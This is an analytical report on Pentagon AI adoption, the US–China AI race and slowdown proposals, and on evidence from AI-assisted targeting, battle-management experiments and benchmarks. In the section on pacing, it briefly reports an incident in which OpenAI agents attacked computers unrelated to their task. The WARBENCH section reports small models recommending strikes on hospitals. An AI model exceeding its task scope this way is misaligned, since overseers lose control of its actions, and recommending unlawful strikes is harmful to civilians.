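GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's best evidence that it can adopt AI quickly. It passed one million users in February 2026, two months after its launch, and reached 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It had 1.7 million around the start of July. In September, Graham (2026) reported the highest figure so far, more than 2 million users in one week.

These figures are not quite consistent. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in that same September week that 1.7 million people had used the portal in total, which is fewer than the number said to have used it in one week. One of the two numbers was probably out of date or counted something else. Officials also gave different dates for the baseline of 80,000 earlier AI users. Emil Michael dated it to December 2025, and his deputy James Mazol to the start of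 the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier.

The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the June total as daily users. That is very unlikely, because Mazol put the number who use generative AI "pretty much every day" at about half a million in September. That is still one in six of the department's three million staff, which is fast adoption for a tool less than a year old and much faster than the adoption of electricity.

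Even an accurate count would not measure readiness, because it does not show what people use the portal for. According to The Next Web, staff use it for tasks such as job descriptions and reports to Congress. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and award packages, and reports that some service members doubted that the portal was a "military force multiplier". ChatGPT and Grok, like Gemini, were approved only for unclassified data when they joined the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), so they can't be used there on secret war plans.

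Faster paperwork could still help indirectly, if it gave a maintenance chief more hours with the aircraft. To find out, the Pentagon would have to compare repair times, planning times or the share of equipment fit for use in units that use the tool heavily and similar units that don't. It has published no such comparison.

Managers can also raise usage by requiring it. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official reasoned, sensibly, that people learn when they are made to practise, but such a rule adds users whether or not the work improves.

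The official who could not connect the portal to an inbox or build agents on it told Vincent that, with a paid Claude subscription at home, they finish in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's rough estimate, and the model at home was different too, but the official attributed it to those limits of the portal. On this account, the Pentagon has acquired the technology without reorganizing its work to make full use of it.

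### Computing power at the edge

AI tools that work at headquarters may not work at what the military calls the edge, where soldiers, ships and aircraft operate near the fighting and an enemy will try to jam or cut their connections. Most military AI systems need a connection, according to The Cipher Brief. OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access to its models only through the cloud, which rules out building them into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which aims partly at AI that works without reliable communications, but it was still at an early stage in June.

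A unit without a connection has to run the model on the chips and electricity it can carry, which usually means a smaller and weaker model. Dotterrer estimates that consumer-grade hardware can match the capabilities of the best models within about twelve months. If so, a disconnected unit is up to a year behind a data centre. The Army's approval process adds to that delay. Courtney found that approval for its office network does not cover field devices, which need a separate assessment.

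Chinese units face the same physical limits. If the year applies to both sides, it cancels out of the formula and the effective lead doesn't change. But the lead that matters at the edge is in small, efficient models, and a country could be ahead in the largest models without being ahead in those. The argument that military strength follows from having the best model looks weakest for this part of warfare.

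Compute is also short in the rear. At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley said that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him because neither the Pentagon nor industry had the capacity. Harper reports that Stanley wants the department to choose models of the right size for each job. That will often mean using a model that is good enough and cheaper to run instead of the most capable one.

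### Speed against testing

A military can field models sooner by testing them less, and the 30-day rule gives it a reason to do so. President Trump repeated the one-month target in a memorandum on 5 June 2026. The memorandum also called for reliable and controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it did not assign an office to ensure this or fund the work.

The Pentagon has also been losing the people who could test AI. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Kane and Chaudhry report that the unit responsible for AI assurance lost staff just as it began to write better test procedures. Congress authorised an evaluation team and a protected environment for testing AI, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines and had set up neither by August 2026.

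Their example of what can go wrong is from 2003, when American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust them. The Patriot was a mature system built for one task, whereas a general model is used for many tasks, changes every few months, and writes fluent recommendations that are easy to believe.

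In a 2024 evaluation by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The test is two years old and covered computer vision, so it is weak evidence about language models. It is still a useful example of the right kind of test, because a military unit compared the machine with the people it is meant to help. No newer public figure exists, although US forces have since used Maven in a war.

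Kane and Chaudhry still want faster adoption, and they answer the objection by separating two checks that people often confuse. A security authorisation establishes whether software would endanger the network it runs on. A capability evaluation establishes whether it does the job, and how it fails. For models that change often, they would make provisional authorisation the default, followed by continuous monitoring, and keep the capability evaluation strict and independent of the vendor. They add that soldiers ignore tools they do not trust. A model that arrives within 30 days but that everyone avoids has not reached routine use, so its fielding delay, as defined above, has not ended.

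Speed and testing don't always conflict, because much of the present delay in adoption is duplicated paperwork. Courtney found that each service sets its own standard of evidence, so the Navy doesn't even have to read the Air Force's tests of a nearly identical maintenance tool. If the services accepted each other's results, they would save months without testing any less.

The reply doesn't fully remove the conflict. Dotterrer objects that while a model is being tested, the same capability is spreading to adversaries. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to repeat their evaluations for each new version, and versions arrive every few months. If a thorough evaluation took two months, it would cut the effective lead in the example from three months to one. Two months seems reasonable for a system that proposes targets, since a wrong answer can kill people, but a short check is enough for one that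 drafts memos. The 30-day rule sets the same deadline for both.

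## The case that the race with China is overstated or dangerous

The writers discussed so far mostly assume that the United States is in a race with China that it has to win, whether they put the best model or the fastest adoption first. Among those who doubt this, some think Washington exaggerates how close China is to winning, and others think racing makes both countries less safe.

### How far ahead is enough

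In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk about a visit to Washington. Several people told her that the United States should tighten its controls on chips and distillation, because it would be more comfortable slowing down with a bigger lead. She asked how big the lead would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Without a number, nobody can show that the United States has met the condition, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation.

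Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Qian argues that people still believe China is catching up or winning because they lump the frontier together with inputs, such as talent, electricity and data, and with results, such as commercial success and the spread of open-weight models.

She finds the same few mistakes throughout. People mistake goals in Chinese policy documents for achievements. They count a resource as a capability, although China's huge electricity supply cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. They generalise from a few famous researchers who returned to China, when most of their peers stayed in the United States. She tests each supposed advantage by whether it could change progress at the frontier during the months a slowdown would last, and concludes that talent and electricity would not change it much.

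American officials' statements support her on one point. In clips played in June on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China a distant second, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race. In September, President Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Others in the administration also oppose a slowdown but believe the lead is about six months, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reported in August. If the size of the lead determined officials' willingness to slow down, Trump should be the most willing. He may see nothing to gain from slowing, however, since he has called fear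 of AI a "hoax".

Qian's test is less useful for military questions because it concerns frontier models, and the AI that military units have also depends on how quickly the military fields it. An advantage in spreading AI could therefore help the PLA without helping any Chinese company overtake OpenAI. Her argument is good evidence against the fear that China will suddenly take the lead in models, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous China's armed forces are.

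Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the official view that losing the lead would be a disaster. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a small advantage in a model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, logistics and alliances also matter. But he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

### When precautions look like threats

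The argument that racing is dangerous starts from what political scientists call the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself cannot prove to its rivals that protection is all it wants, so they arm in response, which the first state takes as confirmation of its fears. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, even if neither intended to attack. The problem is milder when outsiders can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, as they can with a fortress but not with a tank division, which can defend a border or cross it.

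General-purpose models make it hard to tell what a rival is doing. Hickey analyses this with a concept from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, distinguishability, which is how easily other states can separate a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. He finds the line blurred at every stage:

- **Inputs:** the chips that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planning.
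- **Capabilities:** a model that a developer trains to help with medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield.
- **Products:** a company's customer-service chatbot could be converted to psychological operations.
- **Deployment:** conversion takes time and money, and the slower it is, the more chance rivals have to notice it. Company rules on who may use a model, and for what, also affect how its purpose looks from abroad.

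Vaynman and Volpe's other concept is integration, meaning how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Inspecting a deeply integrated technology may also reveal a military's weak points, so states resist inspection. The hardest technologies to monitor are deeply integrated and have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and Hickey thinks foundation models have both traits. Models could help with monitoring by making information easier to analyse, but they also make it easier to fake, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

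Since the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May 2026, Chinese planners have had good reason to treat a new American commercial model as a military one too. American planners have long had the same reason to suspect Chinese models because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

In cyber operations, defence and attack are hard to tell apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the US National Security Agency has used Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, both to test the American military's defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI makes it easier to find and "weaponize" such flaws, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with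 US*. American officials fear that an equivalent Chinese model would help hackers get into power grids and water systems. Each government can reasonably say that it needs such a tool for defence and reasonably see the other's as preparation for an attack.

A very large lead could be more frightening than a small one. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. That could expose missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack only because they are hard to find. The paper is concerned with American submarines, but China has missile submarines too, and its leaders might act before an American lead exposed them. This is a thought experiment, and none of the security experts interviewed for the paper felt able to predict how AI will affect the balance of power.

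So far Beijing's reactions have been economic and verbal. When Amodei proposed slowing AI while holding China back, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Washington of defending its "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing could go further by restricting rare earths, which go into precision-guided missiles and drones, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out. A measure that protects the American lead in models could therefore leave the Pentagon short of missiles, which would hurt readiness more directly than having slightly weaker models.

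The security dilemma explains rivalry only between states that would be content with security. If China's leaders want dominance regardless of what the United States does, American restraint would not reassure them and might help them. People who fear the race and people who want to win it often disagree more about China's aims than about AI.

### Why one lead supports opposite policies

The US lead over China matters most in the debate on slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that, in one incident, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wants outside evaluators inside each company first, then limits that companies in democracies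 agree among themselves, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

In a passage that Qian quotes, he adds that this pacing "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over China. A country that slows down alone can delay its models by no more than its lead before it falls behind. If American companies are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after eighteen months. American models are then nine months behind where they would have been. If American companies slow to a quarter of their speed, the lead is gone after twelve months, and the delay is again nine months.

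Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. But in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By his own figures, slowing development in democracies alone would add a year at best, which explains why he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He would withhold advanced chips from China and stop unauthorised distillation, and in November he also asked for limits on China's remote use of data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

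The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible if the controls slow China by more than American developers slow themselves. But even if the controls are meant as a precaution, Beijing would see them as a threat.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) assumes the same short lead but recommends nearly the opposite policy. Eli Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead, so China has to slow down too. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible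 without losing the race. Senator Sanders's bill for a pause, and his appeal to Trump and Xi to negotiate one, follow similar reasoning.

Chinese developers might also slow down without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they trail American developers by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would never use up the lead if Chinese developers depended entirely on this learning, while Amodei's limit would hold if they did not depend on it at all. The article concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding finished models back for longer would probably preserve it. These estimates rest on a few rough calculations about compute and distillation,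 but they make a one-sided slowdown look less risky than Amodei's arithmetic does.

| Position | American lead | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | A year or more | Go at full speed and share little |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 months | Slow down within the lead, and widen it |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months in public models, perhaps two more in unreleased ones | The United States can slow down alone |
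| Lifland | Far shorter than the years that safety needs | Pause, then seek a deal with Beijing |

These policies differ mainly because their supporters disagree about how much time safety needs. Trump thinks it needs almost no time, Amodei a year or two, and Lifland many years. Someone can also think a lead would be decisive without supporting a race. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Lifland's group, explored how even a small lead could give one country a decisive advantage.

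The China objection is also stronger against some proposals than others. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China did not slow at all, the shorter delay would use up a third of a six-month lead, and the longer one most of it. So fear of China is a fairly weak reason to reject the waiting period outright, but a strong reason to reject a pause of several years that China does not join.

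### Hidden models, surprises and "disarmament"

Anyone planning to give up part of a lead needs to know how big it is, but outsiders cannot see Chinese developers' unreleased models. ChinaTalk argues that counting unreleased models would favour the United States, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. That is probably right for commercial companies today. It is less reassuring about a laboratory that works for the PLA, which would have little reason to publish anything, or a company that caught up during an American slowdown and saw a benefit in keeping quiet.

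Some Chinese models have also been real surprises. DeepSeek's R1 shook stock markets around the world in January 2025 because it came close to American models at a lower cost. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it was ninth. Neither model passed the best American ones, and Qian thinks that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". But Kimi K3 fell in the ranking because American companies kept releasing new models, and it might well have stayed third if they had been holding back that summer. A planned slowdown would have to leave a margin for such surprises, so it could use less of a six-month lead.

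Officials also object that restraint by one side amounts to disarmament, as Cameron Stanley did in September. A former senior official had used the same term in The Philadelphia Inquirer, but about shutting down the government's use of Mythos. Taking a working tool away from the people who defend military networks does resemble disarmament. A slowdown is different because the country keeps every model it has and gets the next one later. Its position relative to China could weaken, and how much that matters depends on whether China also slows.

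Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called many Americans' assumption that China would not engage on AI "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. There is some evidence that Beijing is worried about AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the Inquirer that China will not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but appears "more interested in the case of AI".

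A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute uses a model of a two-player race to examine whether China's fear of an AI catastrophe matters more than its chip supply. According to The New Indian Express, the outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's prize, the cost of losing control of AI, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. In the model, the sprint ends if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. A simple model cannot settle what Beijing would do, but it is a reason to talk to China about the dangers of AI as well as restricting its chips.

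### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by the end of November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The main result on AI came in September at the Washington summit, where the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the talks the AI Dialogue. The White House's version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls them the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to Xinhua, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

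On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. This addresses the part of the security dilemma that better information can reduce. An alert channel could keep Washington from mistaking a runaway Chinese agent for an attack by the Chinese state, or Beijing from making the same mistake about an American agent.

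After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside Xinhua's vaguer account, in which Xi said that AI should stay under human control. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement is the only result of the year that directly concerns how armed forces use AI. Compliance would be very hard to check, since an outsider cannot see whether a person weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

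Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump ruled out a slowdown in September, and the Shenzhen meeting came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. So the United States is trying to widen its lead while it talks to Beijing about accidents. It has adopted much of Amodei's China policy without the slowdown the policy was meant to make possible.

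A deal to slow down would also need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later arms-control treaties could limit missiles because satellites can count them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Hickey thinks compute is the most promising thing to monitor because chips are physical objects. A workable agreement would therefore probably have to limit chips and data centres instead of models.

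The US lead may help to get such an agreement. Medeiros thinks China is interested partly because it sees "a gap in capability" that may favour the United States. If so, Washington has something to bargain with while the gap lasts, and Beijing would have less reason to negotiate once Chinese developers caught up.

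## What foundation models have been shown to do in military work

A lead in AI models is worth widening, using or bargaining with only if better models help armed forces do some task better. The public evidence comes from one war, a few experiments with military staff, and benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for testing models). Most of it measures speed. Few tests measure the quality of the work, and fewer compare a model with the people it would help.

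### Targeting in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States launched Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* links that pace to Maven Smart System, which then ran Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers could ask the two together for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the software could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes a narrower role for Claude itself, which helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets.

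Much of the first day's list of 1,000 targets must have existed before the war, so the figure does not mean that AI found 1,000 targets in a day. The Sentinel quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who called the campaign the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets. The later counts are a better guide to how quickly American forces could find and strike new targets. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets after 13 days. Central Command reported more than 11,000 after 29 days, and the White House, cited by Klare, reported more than 13,000 after 38.

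| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | about 5,000 | about 420 |
| Days 14–29 | about 5,000 | about 310 |
| Days 30–38 | about 2,000 | about 220 |

The daily pace fell by more than three quarters. The software presumably did not slow down, but Iran had fewer targets left, and the United States had limited numbers of aircraft, crews and missiles. After the first days, the speed of drawing up target lists was probably not the main constraint on the campaign.

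Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the strikes on Iran, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to DefenseScoop. Officials argue that this speed kept Iran from rebuilding its defences between strikes. They may be right, but no public study separates the effect of AI from the effect of so much firepower.

The counts also don't show whether the targets were the right ones. The White House said that all of them were legitimate military targets, while Klare notes that The New York Times and other news organisations reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed. Nobody has published the actual error rate, but if it was 1%, American forces hit about 130 wrong sites among the 13,000.

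### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles mistakenly hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

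The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that walls, separate entrances and a playground had set it apart for years, and that an analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

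The Pentagon has investigated the Minab school strike, and unnamed officials described the findings to Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that, with Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site.

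CNN's sources described the software differently, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did include alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who trusted Maven never saw them.

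AI did not choose the school on its own in either account. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. The later findings make that distinction look too simple, because part of the human error was relying on a machine for a check it did not perform.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence of a fault in its software. It has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. AI used this way could make targeting more accurate as well as faster, but no outsider has published a test of the tool.

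The Pentagon has cut the staff who could measure accuracy. The Intercept (2026) reports that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025. It also reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. In May 2026 the department's inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires, according to Army Times (2026). The Straits Times reported in October that officials meant to hold back the Minab report until after the November elections. The public has counts of targets from the largest known use of AI in targeting, but no error rate.

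### Battle management: the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has come closer to a controlled comparison. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) test software for battle management, which means directing aircraft, weapons and sensors as a battle unfolds. Typically, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers have about two weeks to build software for one step of the job, and the Air Force compares the results with those of military crews working without it. MASH, a follow-up in May 2026, linked three steps.

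| Experiment | Step | People alone | With AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | Suggest possible actions against a target | – | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | Officially on par with people, but some plans would have failed |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete courses of action | 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
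| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps | 1 task in up to an hour | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | Not published |

In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, AI tools offered 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). But a general on the programme told reporters that the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons for an attack in cloudy weather.

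Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. Tools this fast shift the work from writing plans to checking them. At one minute each, an officer would need more than 100 hours to check one company's solutions. In practice the officer would look only at the first few, so ranking the solutions well matters more than producing many of them.

DASH 3 is the strongest published evidence that AI can improve the quality of military planning. Crews and AI tools wrote courses of action, complete proposals that account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's proposals were viable and tactically valid, about twice the share for people.

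Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The company behind the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the roughly 20-page briefing into a form its software could use. The comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best result among several tools, 97%, against people's typical performance, 48%.

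Even with these caveats, a well-prepared tool did better than rushed people working outside their specialty. That is useful because war often puts people in that position. But writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Later experiments have added little evidence on quality. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) quotes a captain whose team at first needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and a week later, with the tool, completed five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from the week's practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the MASH data was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*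 describes another DASH, held in July 2026, but gives no performance figures.

The Air Force has not identified which of the tools used foundation models. The organisers of DASH 3 saw no hallucinations, but the fact that they watched for them suggests that at least some of the tools used such models. Others may have been conventional planning software, so the results are only partly evidence about foundation models.

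### Working out what the problem is: MA-Bench

The DASH crews started from a problem that someone had already defined. A real planning staff first has to work out what the problem is from incomplete and partly contradictory documents. US military doctrine calls this step mission analysis. The staff sets out its tasks, the limits on what it may do, the facts it can rely on, the assumptions it has to make, and what the commander still needs to know. Anything it misses here can distort every later step.

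Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, tested how well language models do this. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their test worked as follows:

1. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries, including one over Cuba. Each consists of ten to twelve documents, such as the initial order, an intelligence summary and legal annexes.
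2. The experts wrote a checklist of 74 to 170 yes-or-no items for each crisis, 1,257 in all. Most are points that a good analysis should contain. The rest are mistakes that it should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact.
3. They sorted the items by difficulty. Some answers are in a single document, some require the reader to combine several facts, and some are judgments that no document states.
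4. They gave each item a weight. A critically important point earns 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2. A mistake costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical.
5. Each model received the documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, at least three times for each crisis.
6. Another model, GPT-5.6, marked the briefs against the checklists without seeing the documents.

The weighted score is:

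score = (points earned − points lost through mistakes) ÷ (points available)

Suppose a checklist offers 210 points. A brief that earns 104 of them and loses 14 for one ordinary and one critical mistake scores (104 − 14) ÷ 210, or about 0.43. A brief that makes every required point and no listed mistake scores 1.

Of the twenty models tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right, counting avoided mistakes as correct, and a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was almost level with Claude. The test used only ten crises, so each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and the order at the top could easily change.

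The models were much better at repeating what the documents contained than at drawing conclusions from them. On average, the models in the main comparison made 58% of the required points stated in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer. They did well on constraints (72%) and badly on what the commander still needed to find out (31%).

Six in ten failures were outright omissions, fewer than one in fifty were clearly incorrect statements, and the method could not classify 28%. For example, Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban government's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of its killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power. In another case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude wrote only "willing regional partners".

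Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. An officer who checks a fluent brief line by line will not notice what is missing without also doing the analysis, which takes up much of the time the model saved. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical.

Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high changed scores by at most 0.08, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. Stronger models usually scored higher. Claude Opus 5 beat the smaller Sonnet 5 by 0.12, and GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by about as much. So a lead in models helps in this work, though the gain in these comparisons was about a tenth of the scale.

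The test has no human baseline. A brief of this kind takes a planning team a week or more, so the researchers used their experts' time on the checklists instead. Nobody knows whether a real staff would score 90% or 50%, so it is impossible to say whether 62% is a bad result. Four planners who marked the same 190 items often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6's marks matched the majority's 78% of the time and were about as consistent with the planners' marks as the planners' were with each other. Its marks are therefore reasonable, but a high score still might not mean a better plan.

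### Legal limits and small computers: WARBENCH

A tactically sound plan can still be illegal. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each of 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging whether the recommendations respected international humanitarian law, which protects civilians, hospitals and cultural sites in war and forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military advantage gained. Three language models then applied the checklists and decided by majority vote.

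| Type of model | Models tested | Decisions that complied with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85–92% |
| Large open-weight | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama 4 Maverick | 76–82% |
| Small | Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.2 3B | 31–39% |
| The same small models, compressed | | 8–15% |

The small models broke the law in 61% to 69% of cases. They often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these are legally protected. The large closed models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether the harm from an attack was proportionate. Models of every size mostly broke the law by failing to recognise that a rule applied, and rarely by recognising the rule and violating it anyway.

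On a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of tactical decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in scenarios set in deserts and open country but 0.80 in cities, where there are many civilians and protected buildings. When one side greatly outnumbered the other, models tended either to withdraw too early or to propose reckless attacks.

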